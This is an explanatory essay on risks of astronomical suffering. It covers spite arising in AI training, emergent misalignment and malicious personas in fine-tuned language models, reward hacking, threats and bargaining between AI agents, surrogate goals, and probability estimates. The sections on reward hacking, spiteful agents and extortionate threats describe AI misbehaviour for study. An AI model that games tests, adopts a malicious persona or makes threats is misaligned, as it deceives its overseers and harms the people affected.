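These figures come from the 1,084 people, about 35% of the original sample, who passed checks on attention, honesty and consistency. People failed one check if the share of humanity they said deserves extremely happy lives and the share they said deserves unbearable pain forever added up to more than 110%. Stricter checks left 748 people, who were only slightly less punitive.

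The Pakistani data are the least reliable, since only 13% of that sample passed the checks. Of those who passed, 51% agreed with creating hell, but only 25% also chose "Forever", and 10.5% met all three conditions. None of the samples is representative of its country. For example, 39% of the Americans recruited through one survey company were atheists or agnostics, compared with about 14% of those recruited through another.

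Even people who answered consistently may not want to create eternal pain. Some may have wanted hell as a deterrent, and a threat that nobody carried out might satisfy them. Others may have been expressing how much they hate evil people. A better question would specify that the punishment was secret and couldn't prevent any crimes. Still, if even a tenth of the people in the table meant what they said, around 1% of respondents would want someone to suffer forever.

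Support for creating hell correlated with sadism at 0.25, where 0 would mean no relationship and 1 a perfect one. It correlated with several measures of fanaticism at 0.26 to 0.37. These correlations are all fairly weak, so most of the variation must have other causes, but they support treating fanaticism as a separate danger from sadism.

Believing in hell is very different from wanting to build one. In Christianity and Islam, only God may condemn people to hell. Althaus and colleagues know of no serious theologian who has proposed creating a technological hell, but they worry about fanatics who misread scripture and try to make it come true. They suggest that an AI trying to please a religious fanatic might create heaven and hell because its user expected them to exist. Secular fanatics could create similar punishments for people they considered traitors.

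These scenarios are speculative, and a survey can't show how likely a fanatic is to gain enough power to carry one out. But making AI do what its user intends wouldn't prevent them, because the AI would also follow a fanatic's instructions more reliably.

### Selection for spite

An AI might also want others to suffer even if no person intended it to. DiGiovanni suggests that AI systems could become vengeful through selection pressures like those that made people vengeful. A reputation for revenge can discourage attacks, and in that case it works as a threat. But evolutionary models show that selection can also favour harming others when no threat is involved.

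In these models, spite means paying a cost to harm someone else. This may seem self-defeating, but selection depends on how well an individual does compared with its competitors. Suppose one member of a group of N gives up 1 unit of food to destroy 3 units belonging to a rival. The other N − 1 members lose an average of 3/(N − 1), so the spiteful member gains on them if

3/(N − 1) > 1.

Suppose an agent gives up 1 unit to make a rival lose 3. The agent gains relative to the group only if the other members lose more than 1 unit on average, which requires a group of fewer than four. In a group of three, the others lose an average of 1.5 units, so the agent comes out ahead. In a group of 100, they lose an average of about 0.03, and nearly all the relative benefit of the rival's loss goes to members who gave up nothing.

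AI training could produce the same kind of competition, for instance if developers repeatedly pitted two agents against each other and kept the winner. In a constant-sum game, the players' scores always add up to the same total. If the total is 10, an agent that raises its own score from 5 to 7 also cuts its rival's from 5 to 3, so training would favor an agent that wants its rival to do badly as much as one that wants to do well itself. The two agents would act differently only when the total isn't fixed. Suppose each could choose either 6 points for both players or 5 for itself and 1 for its rival. The agent that wants to do well would choose 6 for both, while the other would give up a point to hurt its rival.

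The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) has studied whether training on constant-sum games makes AI agents spiteful in other settings. CLR's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025) describes this work as unpublished and gives no results. Even if such training makes agents spiteful, they might be satisfied with destroying their rivals. For spite to cause an s-risk, an agent would have to prefer a suffering rival to a dead one and keep enormous numbers of rivals alive to suffer.

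### Near misses

In a near miss, developers almost succeed in giving an AI humane goals, but an error leads it to produce suffering. Suppose they want an AI to fill the universe with people who lead meaningful lives, and it learns from human writing that people find meaning in hardship. It might create vast populations living in struggle and misery. An AI that cared only about paperclips would have no such reason to create people. Partial success in teaching an AI human values could therefore be worse than complete failure.

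An extreme example is Yudkowsky's flipped sign, which would make an AI minimise what people value. OpenAI made a mistake of this kind in 2019 while training a language model to write text that people rated highly. A bug reversed the sign of the reward, so the model learned to write the text that people rated worst. It still wrote fluent English, but the text was sexually explicit because OpenAI had told its raters to give such text very low scores.

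The mistake did little damage and was obvious to anyone who read the text. It shows that sign errors happen, but not that one would go unnoticed in a system powerful enough to cause an s-risk. Testing would probably reveal an AI that tried to do the opposite of everything its developers wanted. A subtler error, such as a slightly wrong idea of what makes a life go well, might be harder to notice and would affect every life the AI created.

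### Malicious personas in language models

The most direct experiments on how AI systems become malicious involve fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples. Researchers have found that fine-tuning a model to misbehave in one narrow way can make it misbehave in unrelated situations too, an effect they call emergent misalignment. CLR, which collaborated on the original paper, describes this as the model adopting a malicious persona, a character that shapes its behaviour across many topics.

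CLR later found that training a model on examples of reward hacking can have the same effect. Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way the developers didn't intend, such as writing a program that recognises a test and prints the expected answers without solving the problem. A CLR case study found that emergent misalignment can occur even when none of the training examples show misaligned behaviour. If so, developers couldn't rule it out just by removing bad examples from the data.

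Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) that the misalignment is broad but uneven, so a model may give much worse answers to some test questions than to others. They could partly predict these differences from the model's internal activity on each question before the narrow fine-tuning. This suggests that some of the unevenness comes from the original model, not just from the fine-tuning examples.

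They also found that fine-tuning changed the model's internal activity in similar ways on the training questions and the test questions. This may help explain why training on a narrow task also changes how the model behaves on other questions. In one fine-tuning task, they tried different learning schedules but found no strong case in which the model learned the examples equally well and stayed better aligned.

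Inoculation prompting, a technique that CLR helped develop, is meant to stop a model from generalising too broadly from its training examples. If the examples show a model cheating on tests, developers put an instruction to cheat in each one. The model can then learn to cheat when told to, without becoming more dishonest in general, and developers leave the instruction out when people use the model. CLR reports that this can prevent emergent misalignment, and that Anthropic found it effective against reward hacking and the resulting misalignment. But developers have to know what behaviour to ask for, so the technique may be harder to use when nothing in the examples looks wrong.

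Such experiments are a long way from an s-risk. They measure how a model behaves in tests, and a misaligned model may deceive users or give dangerous advice without wanting anyone to suffer. To cause an s-risk, a model would have to pursue suffering consistently, gain control of vast resources, and find or create huge numbers of beings that can suffer. The unevenness that Zhang and colleagues found is some evidence against a consistent malicious goal, at least in the models they tested. CLR considers malicious personas an especially worrying kind of alignment failure for s-risks, which seems reasonable because most other failures would give an AI no reason to want suffering for its own sake.

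## Conflict and threats between powerful agents

A war can cause enormous suffering even if neither side wants anyone to suffer. Carrying out a threat can too, even if the person who made it hoped never to do so. These outcomes are puzzling because they are usually bad for everyone involved. For example, two sides that fight and end up with half a territory each would both have been better off splitting it evenly without fighting.

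### Why bargaining fails

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, asked what could stop rational leaders from finding such a deal. Suppose two sides contest a prize worth 100, each has a 50% chance of winning a war, and the war would cost each of them 10. Fighting is then worth 0.5 × 100 − 10 = 40 to each side, so both prefer any split that gives each of them between 40 and 60. More generally, if side A wins with probability p and war costs the two sides c_A and c_B as fractions of the prize, both prefer any deal that gives A a share x with

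p − c_A < x < p + c_B.

Such deals always exist as long as fighting costs something, the prize is divisible and neither side likes gambling for its own sake.

The sides may fail to reach a deal if they disagree about who would win. If each thinks its chance of winning is 70%, each values war at 0.7 × 100 − 10 = 60, and no split of 100 gives both sides 60. When fighting takes 10 from each side, a deal is impossible only if the two estimates add up to more than 120%. If fighting took 30 from each side, both would accept 40 even if each thought its chance was 70%. Very destructive wars should therefore be easier to avoid, although they are much worse when they happen.

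Fearon argues that fully rational leaders with the same information would make the same estimate of their odds in a war, so if they disagree, one side must know something the other doesn't. They could share what they know, but each has a reason to exaggerate. In 1904, Russian leaders thought they could almost certainly defeat Japan, while Japan's chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty if his forces attacked at once. The Japanese knew more about both armies, but the Russians had no reason to believe anything Japan announced. Mobilising troops is more convincing than talking, but it can increase the risk of war.

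War can also break out when both sides agree on the odds. Suppose A thinks there is a 60% chance that war would cost B 30 and a 40% chance that it would cost B only 10. In either case, B would accept a demand of up to 60. If A demands 80, B accepts only if war would cost it 30. Otherwise B fights, which leaves A with 40. Demanding 80 is therefore worth 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 40 = 64 to A, more than the 60 it could get without risking war, so a rational A runs a 40% risk of war.

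Some deals fail because nobody can enforce them. Suppose A's chance of winning will rise to 90% next year. A will then insist on at least 80, leaving B with at most 20. If a war today would settle the matter for good, B expects 40 from fighting now, so it attacks. A would promise to continue giving B 40, but B has no reason to believe A will keep the promise once A is stronger.

A similar problem arises when the prize is indivisible, such as a holy site. A fair lottery is worth 50 to each side, more than the 40 each expects from war. But the loser of the lottery gets nothing and still expects 40 from fighting. Fearon doubts that many disputes are truly indivisible, since the sides can usually pay each other or take turns. Mafia families have apparently used lotteries to share out construction contracts, presumably because they could make the losers accept the result.

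Even complete information and binding promises don't guarantee peace, because the sides still have to choose one deal out of many. One might insist on 55 because it did more of the work, and the other on 50 because equal shares are fair. If each has already bound itself to refuse anything less, they will fight over a gap of 5 and lose a total of 20. In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton calls these incompatible commitments and considers them a central way for rational agents to end up in a catastrophic conflict.

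### Why threats work and why people carry them out

*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who wants her competitor Bob to leave the local market. An AI agent makes Bob's decisions, and Alice tells it that she will spend $100 on advertisements attacking his business unless he leaves. Suppose Bob would lose 6 units by leaving and 10 from the advertisements. His agent should give in if it thinks there is more than a 60% chance that Alice will go ahead. If he would lose only 5 from the advertisements, it should never give in. Alice therefore has a reason to threaten whatever Bob dislikes most among the things she can afford to do.

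Once Bob's agent has refused, running the advertisements costs Alice $100 and gains her nothing directly. She might still do it so that others take her future threats seriously. She might also have bound herself in advance, for instance by handing the decision to a program, because she expected Bob to give in. If Bob's agent had also bound itself to refuse because it expected her to back down, each has misjudged the other and the harm occurs.

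Caring about suffering makes an agent vulnerable to this kind of pressure. An AI that cares only about paperclips wouldn't give up anything to stop someone from torturing digital minds, so nobody would gain by threatening to do it. An AI that cares about every victim might give up a great deal, and a threatener could demand more by threatening more victims. Baumann warns in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* that an AI that has learned human preferences could attract threats to violate them, for example by killing people. Good values could therefore contribute to an s-risk, even if the agent is strongly motivated to prevent one.

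Baumann mentions a proposal by the researcher Stuart Armstrong to limit how bad any outcome can seem to an agent. This would remove the incentive to make threats beyond that limit. But the agent would have no reason to stop a real disaster that had reached the limit from getting worse.

### Surrogate goals

Baumann proposes giving the agent a surrogate goal, an idea he credits to a conversation with Caspar Oesterheld. A surrogate goal is an extra goal of preventing something harmless, which the agent takes as seriously as its owner's real goals. For example, Bob could make his agent treat Alice burning $100 as just as bad as her spending $100 on hostile advertisements. Alice could then threaten to burn the money instead.

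In the table, leaving the market costs Bob 6 and gains Alice 6, and carrying out either threat costs Alice 1.

| What happens | Alice | Bob's loss if she threatens advertisements | Loss his agent sees if she threatens to burn money | Bob's real loss if she threatens to burn money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent gives in | +6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| The agent refuses and Alice backs down | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
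| The agent refuses and Alice carries out the threat | −1 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

If these three outcomes have chances of 50%, 20% and 30%, the surrogate goal reduces Bob's expected loss from 6 to 3. Alice expects to gain 2.7 either way, so she has no reason to object. Bob still loses the market half the time, because the method doesn't stop extortion. It only makes carrying out a threat harmless. For an AI facing threats to torture simulated minds, Clifton suggests the harmless event could be a simulation of clouds.

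The method fails if Alice doesn't believe that the agent has the new goal. People usually infer an agent's values from its behaviour. If the agent regularly used Bob's resources to stop people from burning money, Alice would believe it had the goal, but those resources would go to something Bob doesn't care about. If it ignored burning money except when threatened, it would seem to be bluffing. Baumann suggests in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* building AI systems whose goals others can inspect directly.

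To avoid wasting resources, the harmless event should be something that almost never happens. Baumann's example is the creation of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimetres across. Alternatively, the goal could become active only when somebody makes a threat. The agent would then have to distinguish threats from ordinary offers to trade, which Baumann considers quite difficult.

The harmless threat also has to suit the threatener about as well as the original. If burning money is more expensive or less effective for Alice than advertising, she will go back to advertising. If it is much cheaper, or if advertising is illegal, the surrogate goal will encourage her to make more threats. Bob may not know which is true. For example, Alice might own a newspaper that prints her advertisements at half price. *Surrogate goals and private information* (Baumann, 2019) models this problem for a threatener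 who knows more than the target about her own costs, such as damage to her reputation. To be safe, Bob can make the harmless threat more attractive to Alice, but that weakens his bargaining position.

A threatener might also combine the original threat with the harmless one to increase the pressure. Baumann suggests making the agent dislike larger platinum spheres more, so that a threatener who wants to raise the stakes can threaten to make a bigger one. Threats that affect several people create another difficulty. If Bob and his relatives all fear his death but each adopts a different surrogate goal, a single death threat pressures the whole family, while a threat to make a sphere pressures only one of them.

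Yudkowsky doubts that an agent would keep a surrogate goal, because once it cares about platinum spheres, it has a reason to protect that goal with another surrogate, or to delete the goal so that nobody can threaten it. Baumann replies that the agent could also value keeping its new goals. That seems a reasonable answer for an AI whose designers included the surrogate goal from the start. Surrogate goals would not help against a sadist, who would refuse a harmless substitute.

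Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether AI agents based on language models can treat a threat to burn money like an ordinary threat. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equally expensive threat to burn money. Simply instructing the model to adopt the surrogate goal worked much less well than fine-tuning it or using three separate prompts. The first prompt has the model check whether a scenario contains a threat to burn money, and the second has it rewrite any such threat as an ordinary one. The third has it respond to the result, and doesn't mention surrogate goals because the model might be more willing to refuse if the prompt revealed that only money was at stake.

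The three-prompt procedure also had the fewest side effects, because any scenario that the first step doesn't flag goes to the model unchanged. But the model could only give in or refuse, and all the fine-tuning used GPT-3.5, which is now very old. The results suggest that getting the desired behaviour is feasible, but they provide little evidence on the harder problem of convincing a powerful threatener that the behaviour is real.

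### Safe Pareto improvements

Surrogate goals are one example of a safe Pareto improvement, a concept that Oesterheld introduced with the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer. Such an improvement is a change in how agents delegate or bargain that leaves every party at least as well off as before. It is "safe" because this holds however the original interaction would have gone. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) gives the example of choosing whether two people will play Chicken or receive $5 each. Unlike a safe Pareto improvement, this choice requires predicting how they would play Chicken, because that determines which option is better for them.

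Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, show how such an agreement could work. In Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each chooses to dare or swerve. In their version, the second driver can also concede, which gives the first driver a payoff of 8 and the second driver nothing. She would normally never concede, because swerving is always better for her. But conceding produces the largest combined payoff, so both drivers can gain if she concedes and the first driver pays her.

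Before the game, the drivers agree to each write down "dare" or "swerve" in private, reveal their answers, and then do whatever the agreement says for that pair.

| Written choices | Payoffs without the agreement | Payoffs with the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| First dares, second swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| First swerves, second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

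If the first driver writes "dare" and the second "swerve", the second concedes and the first pays her 3, leaving them with 5 and 3. If both write "dare", they draw lots, with a 5 in 12 chance that they really crash. Otherwise both swerve. Each driver's average payoff is −2 instead of −9.

Every new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5, so each driver has the same reasons to dare or swerve as before. If they choose as they would have in the old game, neither can end up worse off. They can therefore sign the agreement even if each is sure that the other would have swerved.

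Selling a contract to an outsider can also help. In another version of Chicken, a crash is worth a total of −18 to the two drivers, and every other outcome is worth a total of 6. The drivers sell a contract that pays its holder 24 if both write "dare". If both do, they pay the 24 instead of crashing, which leaves them with −9 each, the same as a crash. If a buyer thinks each driver has a one in six chance of writing "dare", the contract is worth 24/36, or two thirds of a unit, and the drivers keep the price whatever happens.

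Sauerberg and Oesterheld also tested their methods on 50,000 random two-player games of each size from three to nine options per player. Letting players pay each other made safe improvements much more common, but it tended to make choosing among them harder because the players could divide the gains in more ways.

In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024) studied agents that act through programs able to respond to each other. If the programs' usual choices would clash, they switch to an outcome that is better for both agents. Suppose two agents each demand 60 out of 100. With the kind of fallback studied in the paper, each would get at least the 40 it would have received by accepting the other's demand, and they wouldn't have to fight.

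In another version, which DiGiovanni describes in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, agents simulate a war and accept the result. This would defeat the purpose if the simulation were detailed enough to contain minds that suffer.

DiGiovanni's agenda, which the Center on Long-Term Risk published in April 2026, is mainly about why agents might not use these methods. If a fallback makes conflict less harmful, an agent that would have demanded 50 might demand 60, much as people may take more risks when they have insurance. Its rival would then be better off rejecting the fallback. As a possible solution, DiGiovanni suggests that agents could make the same demands whether or not the other side takes part, but researchers haven't settled exactly what this requires. Two agents might also insist on different safe improvements, which would recreate the original bargaining problem.

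The 2024 results also assume that agents commit at the same time and can verify how each other's programs would have responded to different commitments. In the agenda's conceptual work, the center will examine what happens when these assumptions fail. It also plans to test whether current AI models recommend commitments that rule out safe improvements, and to prepare for AI systems to help with the research.

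DiGiovanni expects advanced AI systems to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but thinks people or early AI systems could rule them out by mistake. Suppose developers forbid an AI to change its values without human approval, and a war between AI systems then kills everyone. The AI could no longer adopt a surrogate goal, because nobody would be left to approve it. In 2025 the Center on Long-Term Risk started drafting policies for AI companies that would make such mistakes less likely, while studying when its own efforts could backfire. The argument for this work depends on AI systems being able to make binding commitments before they are wise enough to make them carefully. That is possible, but it might be true only for a short period.

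### Whether advanced agents would fight

Advanced AI systems might avoid conflict much better than people do. Clifton describes how they could reveal their strength and intentions by letting rivals inspect copies of them. They could also jointly build a new AI whose goal is to carry out their treaty. In the earlier examples, these measures would correct the two 70% estimates that can't both be right and make the loser of a lottery accept the result.

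*What would power-seeking misaligned AGI actually do?* makes a broader case for optimism, arguing partly from examples in nature that power-seeking agents with different goals usually end up cooperating, avoiding each other or ignoring each other. This is a good reason to expect most encounters to end peacefully, but it is weaker evidence about the worst cases, because a single conflict could cause an s-risk.

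An agent could also ignore threats. If everyone knows that it will never give in, a threatener who only wants resources has nothing to gain by threatening it. This seems a strong defence when others can see the policy before they commit themselves. But a threatener could adopt a policy of carrying out every threat, in the hope that its targets will adapt. If it then threatens an agent that never gives in, the result is the worst outcome in Bob's table. Baumann also worries that threateners might punish agents for refusing to give in, to discourage others from doing the same.

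Clifton has several replies to the optimists. AI systems might become able to start destructive conflicts before they can inspect each other or design trustworthy successors. Even if they could make themselves transparent, doing so might take so long that a rival would gain a decisive advantage. Some civilisations might be so complex that the only way to find out how willing they are to fight is to run resource-intensive simulations of them.

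Transparency also can't fully solve the problem of incompatible commitments, because an agent may have to commit before it knows what others will do. Clifton suggests adding a backup commitment, under which agents whose demands clash try a second round of bargaining before they fight. Making binding commitments a little easier could even make matters worse, because more agents might commit to carrying out threats before their targets had reliable ways to respond.

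Intelligent agents might also change themselves to bargain better. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) argues that an AGI could have a reason to alter its own goals to cooperate, make promises or resist blackmail. But the same ability could help it threaten or blackmail others. It is therefore hard to predict whether greater intelligence would make threats rarer.

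Another reason an agreement that suits the AI systems might not protect anyone else is that, in Fearon's model, each side tries to avoid its own costs. If two AI systems don't care about suffering and a war would cost each of them 10, they have the same incentive to settle whether the war would harm nobody or a trillion sentient minds. Conversely, a war between unconscious machines could destroy vast resources without causing any suffering. Threats are more worrying in this respect, because a threatener has a specific reason to create minds that suffer if its target cares about suffering.

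## How likely and how large suffering risks are

Indifference, malice, accidents and threats could each lead to an s-risk, but few researchers, if any, have published a probability for s-risks as a whole. Most of the estimates people quote are for related questions, such as whether space settlement would increase suffering or whether computers will ever have feelings.

### Published estimates

Tomasik estimates about a 70% chance that space colonisation by humans or their successors would cause more suffering than it prevents. The estimate does not weigh happiness against suffering, so a colony of a million happy people and one miserable person would count as causing more suffering than it prevents, unless the settlers also relieved suffering somewhere. Tomasik's *Summary of My Beliefs and Values on Big Questions* gives 72% for nearly the same claim, but describes most of the numbers on its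 list as quick intuitive guesses.

One of his main reasons is that Earth intercepts less than a billionth of the Sun's output. A civilisation that captured the rest could run far more minds than there are wild animals to rescue, so total suffering would rise unless very few of those minds suffered.

Tomasik also considers aliens who might settle the same region if humanity didn't. Suppose settlement guided by human values would cause half as much suffering as alien settlement, but there is a 50% chance that settlement from Earth would stop being guided by those values and cause just as much suffering as alien settlement. On average, settlement from Earth would then cause 75% as much suffering as alien settlement. It would reduce expected suffering only if the chance of aliens coming were above 75%, a probability Tomasik finds hard to defend.

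Stafforini's *My beliefs*, a response to an earlier version of Tomasik's list, gave a 1% chance that colonisation would cause "net suffering", where Tomasik had given 71%. Much of the gap arose because Stafforini took "net suffering" to mean more suffering than happiness. He thought there was a 99% chance that colonisation would increase the total amount of suffering. He has since withdrawn both of his estimates. Tomasik has suggested slightly under 50% for the question as Stafforini understood it, if one weighs happiness and suffering as a typical classical utilitarian would.

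Comparisons with extinction give a rough idea of how likely s-risks are. Daniel argued in 2017 that s-risks are not much less likely than extinction caused by AI, while DiGiovanni thinks the worst s-risks seem much less likely than extinction. Both could be right, because smaller s-risks could be fairly likely even if the worst ones are not.

The most detailed forecasts are about digital minds. In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025, mostly digital minds researchers, AI specialists, philosophers and other academics, and professional forecasters. They asked only about computer systems with subjective experience and at least roughly a human's capacity to be benefited or harmed. The median respondent gave a 90% chance that such minds are possible and a 73% chance that somebody will create one. The median probabilities of one being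 created were 20% by 2030, 50% by 2050 and 65% by 2100.

Respondents then had to assume that the first digital mind would be a machine-learning system created by 2040. The median respondent expected digital minds to match the combined welfare capacity of a billion humans within five years, and of a trillion within ten. The mean answers were about 89 and 498 years because a few people expected very slow growth, and these figures exclude those who answered "never".

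Welfare capacity is how much good or harm these minds could experience, so it doesn't show how much they will suffer. The median respondent expected these minds' overall welfare after ten years to be 5 on a scale from 1 (strongly negative) to 7 (strongly positive), and 20% expected it to be negative.

Caviola and Saad warn that the survey probably overrepresents people who consider digital minds likely or important. The median estimate of the chance of digital minds by 2040 was about 50% among AI specialists and researchers on digital minds, but 15% among professional forecasters, of whom there were only seven. But they cite a larger survey of AI researchers whose median estimate was also a 50% chance of conscious AI by 2050.

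In *My Answers to the Big Questions* (last updated in March 2026), Anthis (2021) gives a 67% chance that artificial consciousness will emerge as AI becomes more capable. He thinks current definitions of consciousness are too vague for there to be a fact about which systems have it, so his estimate is partly a forecast of how people will define the word.

| Estimate | What it measures | Why it isn't the probability of an s-risk |
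|---|---|---|
| Tomasik: 72% | Space colonisation, if it happens, causes more suffering than it prevents | The increase could be small, and colonisation may not happen |
| Stafforini: 1%, since withdrawn | Colonisation, if it happens, leads to more suffering than happiness | An s-risk can occur in a mostly happy future |
| Caviola and Saad: 65% | Someone creates a digital mind by 2100 | There might be only a few, and they might be happy |
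| Caviola and Saad: 20% | Share of respondents who expect digital minds' overall welfare to be negative | This is a share of people, and the total suffering could still be small |
| Anthis: 67% | AI becomes conscious as its capabilities grow | It says nothing about welfare or numbers |

### From stars and computers to numbers of minds

The size of an s-risk in a settled universe is a product of four numbers:

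sufferers = galaxies settled × stars per galaxy × minds per star × share who suffer severely.

Sotala and Gloor cite estimates of 10^25 minds per star and tens of millions of reachable galaxies. Ten million galaxies of about 10^11 stars each would then hold 10^43 minds. The number of minds per star is roughly what a star's energy would allow. The Sun gives off about 4 × 10^26 watts, or 40 watts for each of 10^25 minds, which is about twice what a human brain uses.

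Some of Caviola and Saad's respondents started from computing power instead. If a digital mind needs as much computing as a human brain, which they put at about 10^15 basic operations per second, a trillion minds need 10^27. They thought this much might be available when the first digital mind appears, because the computing power used to train AI has been growing 4.6-fold a year and algorithms have been getting three times as efficient each year, which multiplies effective computing power by about 14 annually. But the brain estimate is very uncertain. If a mind needs 10^18 operations per second, the same computers could run only a billion minds.

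| Scenario | Minds at one time | Sufferers if one in a billion suffers severely |
|---|---|---|
| Digital minds equivalent to a trillion humans | 10^12 | 1,000 |
| Computers using all the energy of one star | 10^25 | 10^16 |
| Ten billion people living near one star in a thousand, across ten million galaxies | 10^25 | 10^16 |
| Computers using all the energy of every star in ten million galaxies | 10^43 | 10^34 |

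The result depends mostly on the assumption that computers can have minds that feel. With a thousand times fewer galaxies, there would still be 10^40 minds, but if computers can't feel anything, the last row contains no minds. Biological people would have to settle ten million galaxies to match the population that computers might support around a single star.

Even a trillion digital minds might not suffer enough to constitute an s-risk. Suppose 1% of them, or ten billion, suffered severely at any given time. About 10^11 humans have ever lived. If those humans suffered severely for an average of three years each, the digital minds' suffering would match the human total in 30 years but would take 30,000 years to exceed it a thousandfold. Including animal suffering would raise the threshold further.

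### Many routes to the same kind of disaster

The Center on Long-Term Risk argues that the chance of astronomical suffering may be fairly high even if every specific scenario is unlikely, because only one of them has to happen. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Non-Negligible* adds that industrial animal farming and permanent tyranny could still cause suffering risks if digital minds are impossible.

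If there are ten independent routes to an s-risk, each with a 1% chance, the chance of at least one happening is 9.6% (1 − 0.99^10). People often underestimate such totals. The Center on Long-Term Risk cites a 1993 study by Bar-Hillel and Neter, who found that people even judged "A or B" to be less likely than A alone.

However, the routes may not be independent, because digital labour, detailed simulations and threats against simulated victims all require computers that can feel, and most routes also require space settlement. The 1% figures could be wrong too.

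| Assumption | Chance of at least one s-risk |
|---|---|
| Ten independent routes, each with a 1% chance | 9.6% |
| A shared condition has a 10% chance, and each route then has a 10% chance | 6.5% |
| A shared condition has a 2% chance, and each route then has a 50% chance | 2.0% |
| All ten routes happen together or not at all | 1.0% |
| The routes are independent, but each has only a 0.1% chance | 1.0% |
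| The same dangers appear on a longer list as 20 routes, each still given 1% | 18.2% |

In each of the first four rows, every route has a 1% chance overall, so the expected number that occur is 0.1. If the suffering from different routes adds up, expected suffering is also the same in all four rows. Shared causes make it less likely that any route occurs, but more likely that several occur together. Exaggerated probabilities are a more serious problem because correcting them reduces expected suffering as well as the chance that any route occurs.

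Modest errors in the estimated chance of each step on a route to large-scale suffering can greatly change the overall estimate, and they are hard to detect. A route that requires five steps, each with a 40% chance once the earlier ones have happened, has about a 1% chance overall. If each step has a 25% chance, the total is about 0.1%. Few people could say with confidence whether the chance that a spacefaring civilisation would run detailed simulations of animals is closer to 40% or 25%.

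Nobody can list in advance every way that large-scale suffering could arise. The Center for Reducing Suffering points out that earlier generations couldn't have imagined the injuries caused by nuclear weapons, and future technologies may create new forms of suffering too. But unexpected discoveries could also reduce suffering. Tomasik thinks there is perhaps a 10% chance that, on reflection, he would see significant parts of the physical universe as full of suffering. If they are, people might learn to redesign the physical processes involved. Unknown possibilities are therefore a weak reason to choose a high estimate, though they are a good reason to avoid one very close to zero.

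Psychological biases could distort estimates in either direction. The Center on Long-Term Risk argues that optimism and a reluctance to think about horrors lead people to underestimate s-risks. But people who spend years studying s-risks may come to see them as more plausible than they are.

### Whether happiness will exceed suffering a million to one

Some prominent effective altruists privately told Althaus and Gloor that they expected the future to contain a million times as much happiness as suffering. In their article for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Althaus and Gloor call this ratio far too high and think it would need enormous amounts of evidence. They accept that expected happiness probably exceeds expected suffering, perhaps by quite a lot, if extreme happiness and extreme suffering are treated as equally important.

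Suppose every possible future contains the same amount of feeling, with a 99% chance that it is all happiness and a 1% chance that it is half happiness and half suffering. Suffering then makes up 0.5% of the expected total, so the ratio of expected happiness to expected suffering is 199 to 1. For this ratio to be a million to one, the chance of the half-and-half future would have to be about one in 500,000.

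An optimist could reply that good futures will be much larger than mixed ones, because people who value happiness will create as much of it as they can. If the happy future contains 10,000 times as much feeling as the mixed one, and the mixed one has a 1% chance of happening, the ratio of expected happiness to expected suffering is about two million to one. But a future devoted to suffering could be just as large as the happy one. Adding a one-in-a-million chance of such a future reduces the ratio to about 660,000 to one.

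Extreme ratios are therefore possible, but they depend on confident guesses about the size and probability of futures unlike anything in history. Tomasik suggests that a ratio between 2 and 50 is reasonable for someone who weighs pain and pleasure as most people do, though he thinks most people give pain far too little weight. Althaus and Gloor note that a few unlikely but enormously happy futures may account for most expected happiness, so the average future could be much better than the typical one.

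If only one in a million of 10^43 minds suffered, 10^37 minds would still be suffering, which could be an s-risk.

### Reasons to think the risks are small

Very few people want others to suffer on a vast scale. Stafforini thinks suffering is unlikely to exceed happiness because the agents who shape the future will strongly prefer happiness. *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* argues that most of the expected harm plausibly comes from futures controlled by indifferent or malicious agents. If so, what most people want matters less than who gains power, and surveys of what people want, such as the one on eternal punishment, can't show who that will be.

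Conflict might also be less common than some writers fear. *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, a reply to the writer Phil Torres, calls his picture of conflict between space settlers largely flawed. It still says s-risks should be part of any strategic discussion of humanity's future in space.

One of the best arguments for optimism is that a very rich civilisation could probably afford to prevent most suffering even if it cared only a little. But almost everyone would have to take part. If owners protected 99.9% of the 10^25 minds around a star, 10^22 would remain unprotected. Owners would also have to know that their machines can suffer. The median respondent in Caviola and Saad's survey expected people to create only 37% of digital minds on purpose during the first ten years, and respondents generally expected the public to underestimate how much these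 minds could be benefited or harmed. Researchers can gather evidence by studying how much companies and consumers are willing to pay for animal welfare, and later for AI welfare.

Computers may never be conscious, and some of Caviola and Saad's respondents thought experience might require biological matter. But moderate doubt does little to lower the expected number of digital sufferers. A 50% chance that computers can't feel halves that number, and even a 99% chance reduces it only a hundredfold. Someone who is almost certain that computers can't feel has a stronger objection. Experiments are unlikely to settle whether computers can feel any time soon, because theories of consciousness differ on what would count as evidence.

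An AI indifferent to suffering might have no use for minds that can feel. Stafforini thinks an AGI outside human control would probably cause no suffering. He gives only a 5% chance that human control of AGI would lead to less expected suffering, because he expects a human future to contain some suffering along with much more happiness. Tomasik gives a similar claim a 52% chance.

Tomasik disagrees because he thinks even a paperclip maximiser might have a use for sentient workers or test subjects. The Center on Long-Term Risk adds that an AI indifferent to suffering would create it for even a slight benefit. Research on how advanced AI systems work could show whether they need processes that resemble pain. But Stafforini and Tomasik would still disagree about which of those processes count as suffering.

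The same processes might also create happiness by accident. Althaus and Gloor admit this, but argue that human values are complex, so fewer arrangements of matter would be very good than very bad. This argument is persuasive if a good life requires relationships, achievements and a meaningful history, but much weaker if a moment of pleasure is valuable wherever it occurs.

### Tiny probabilities of vast harm

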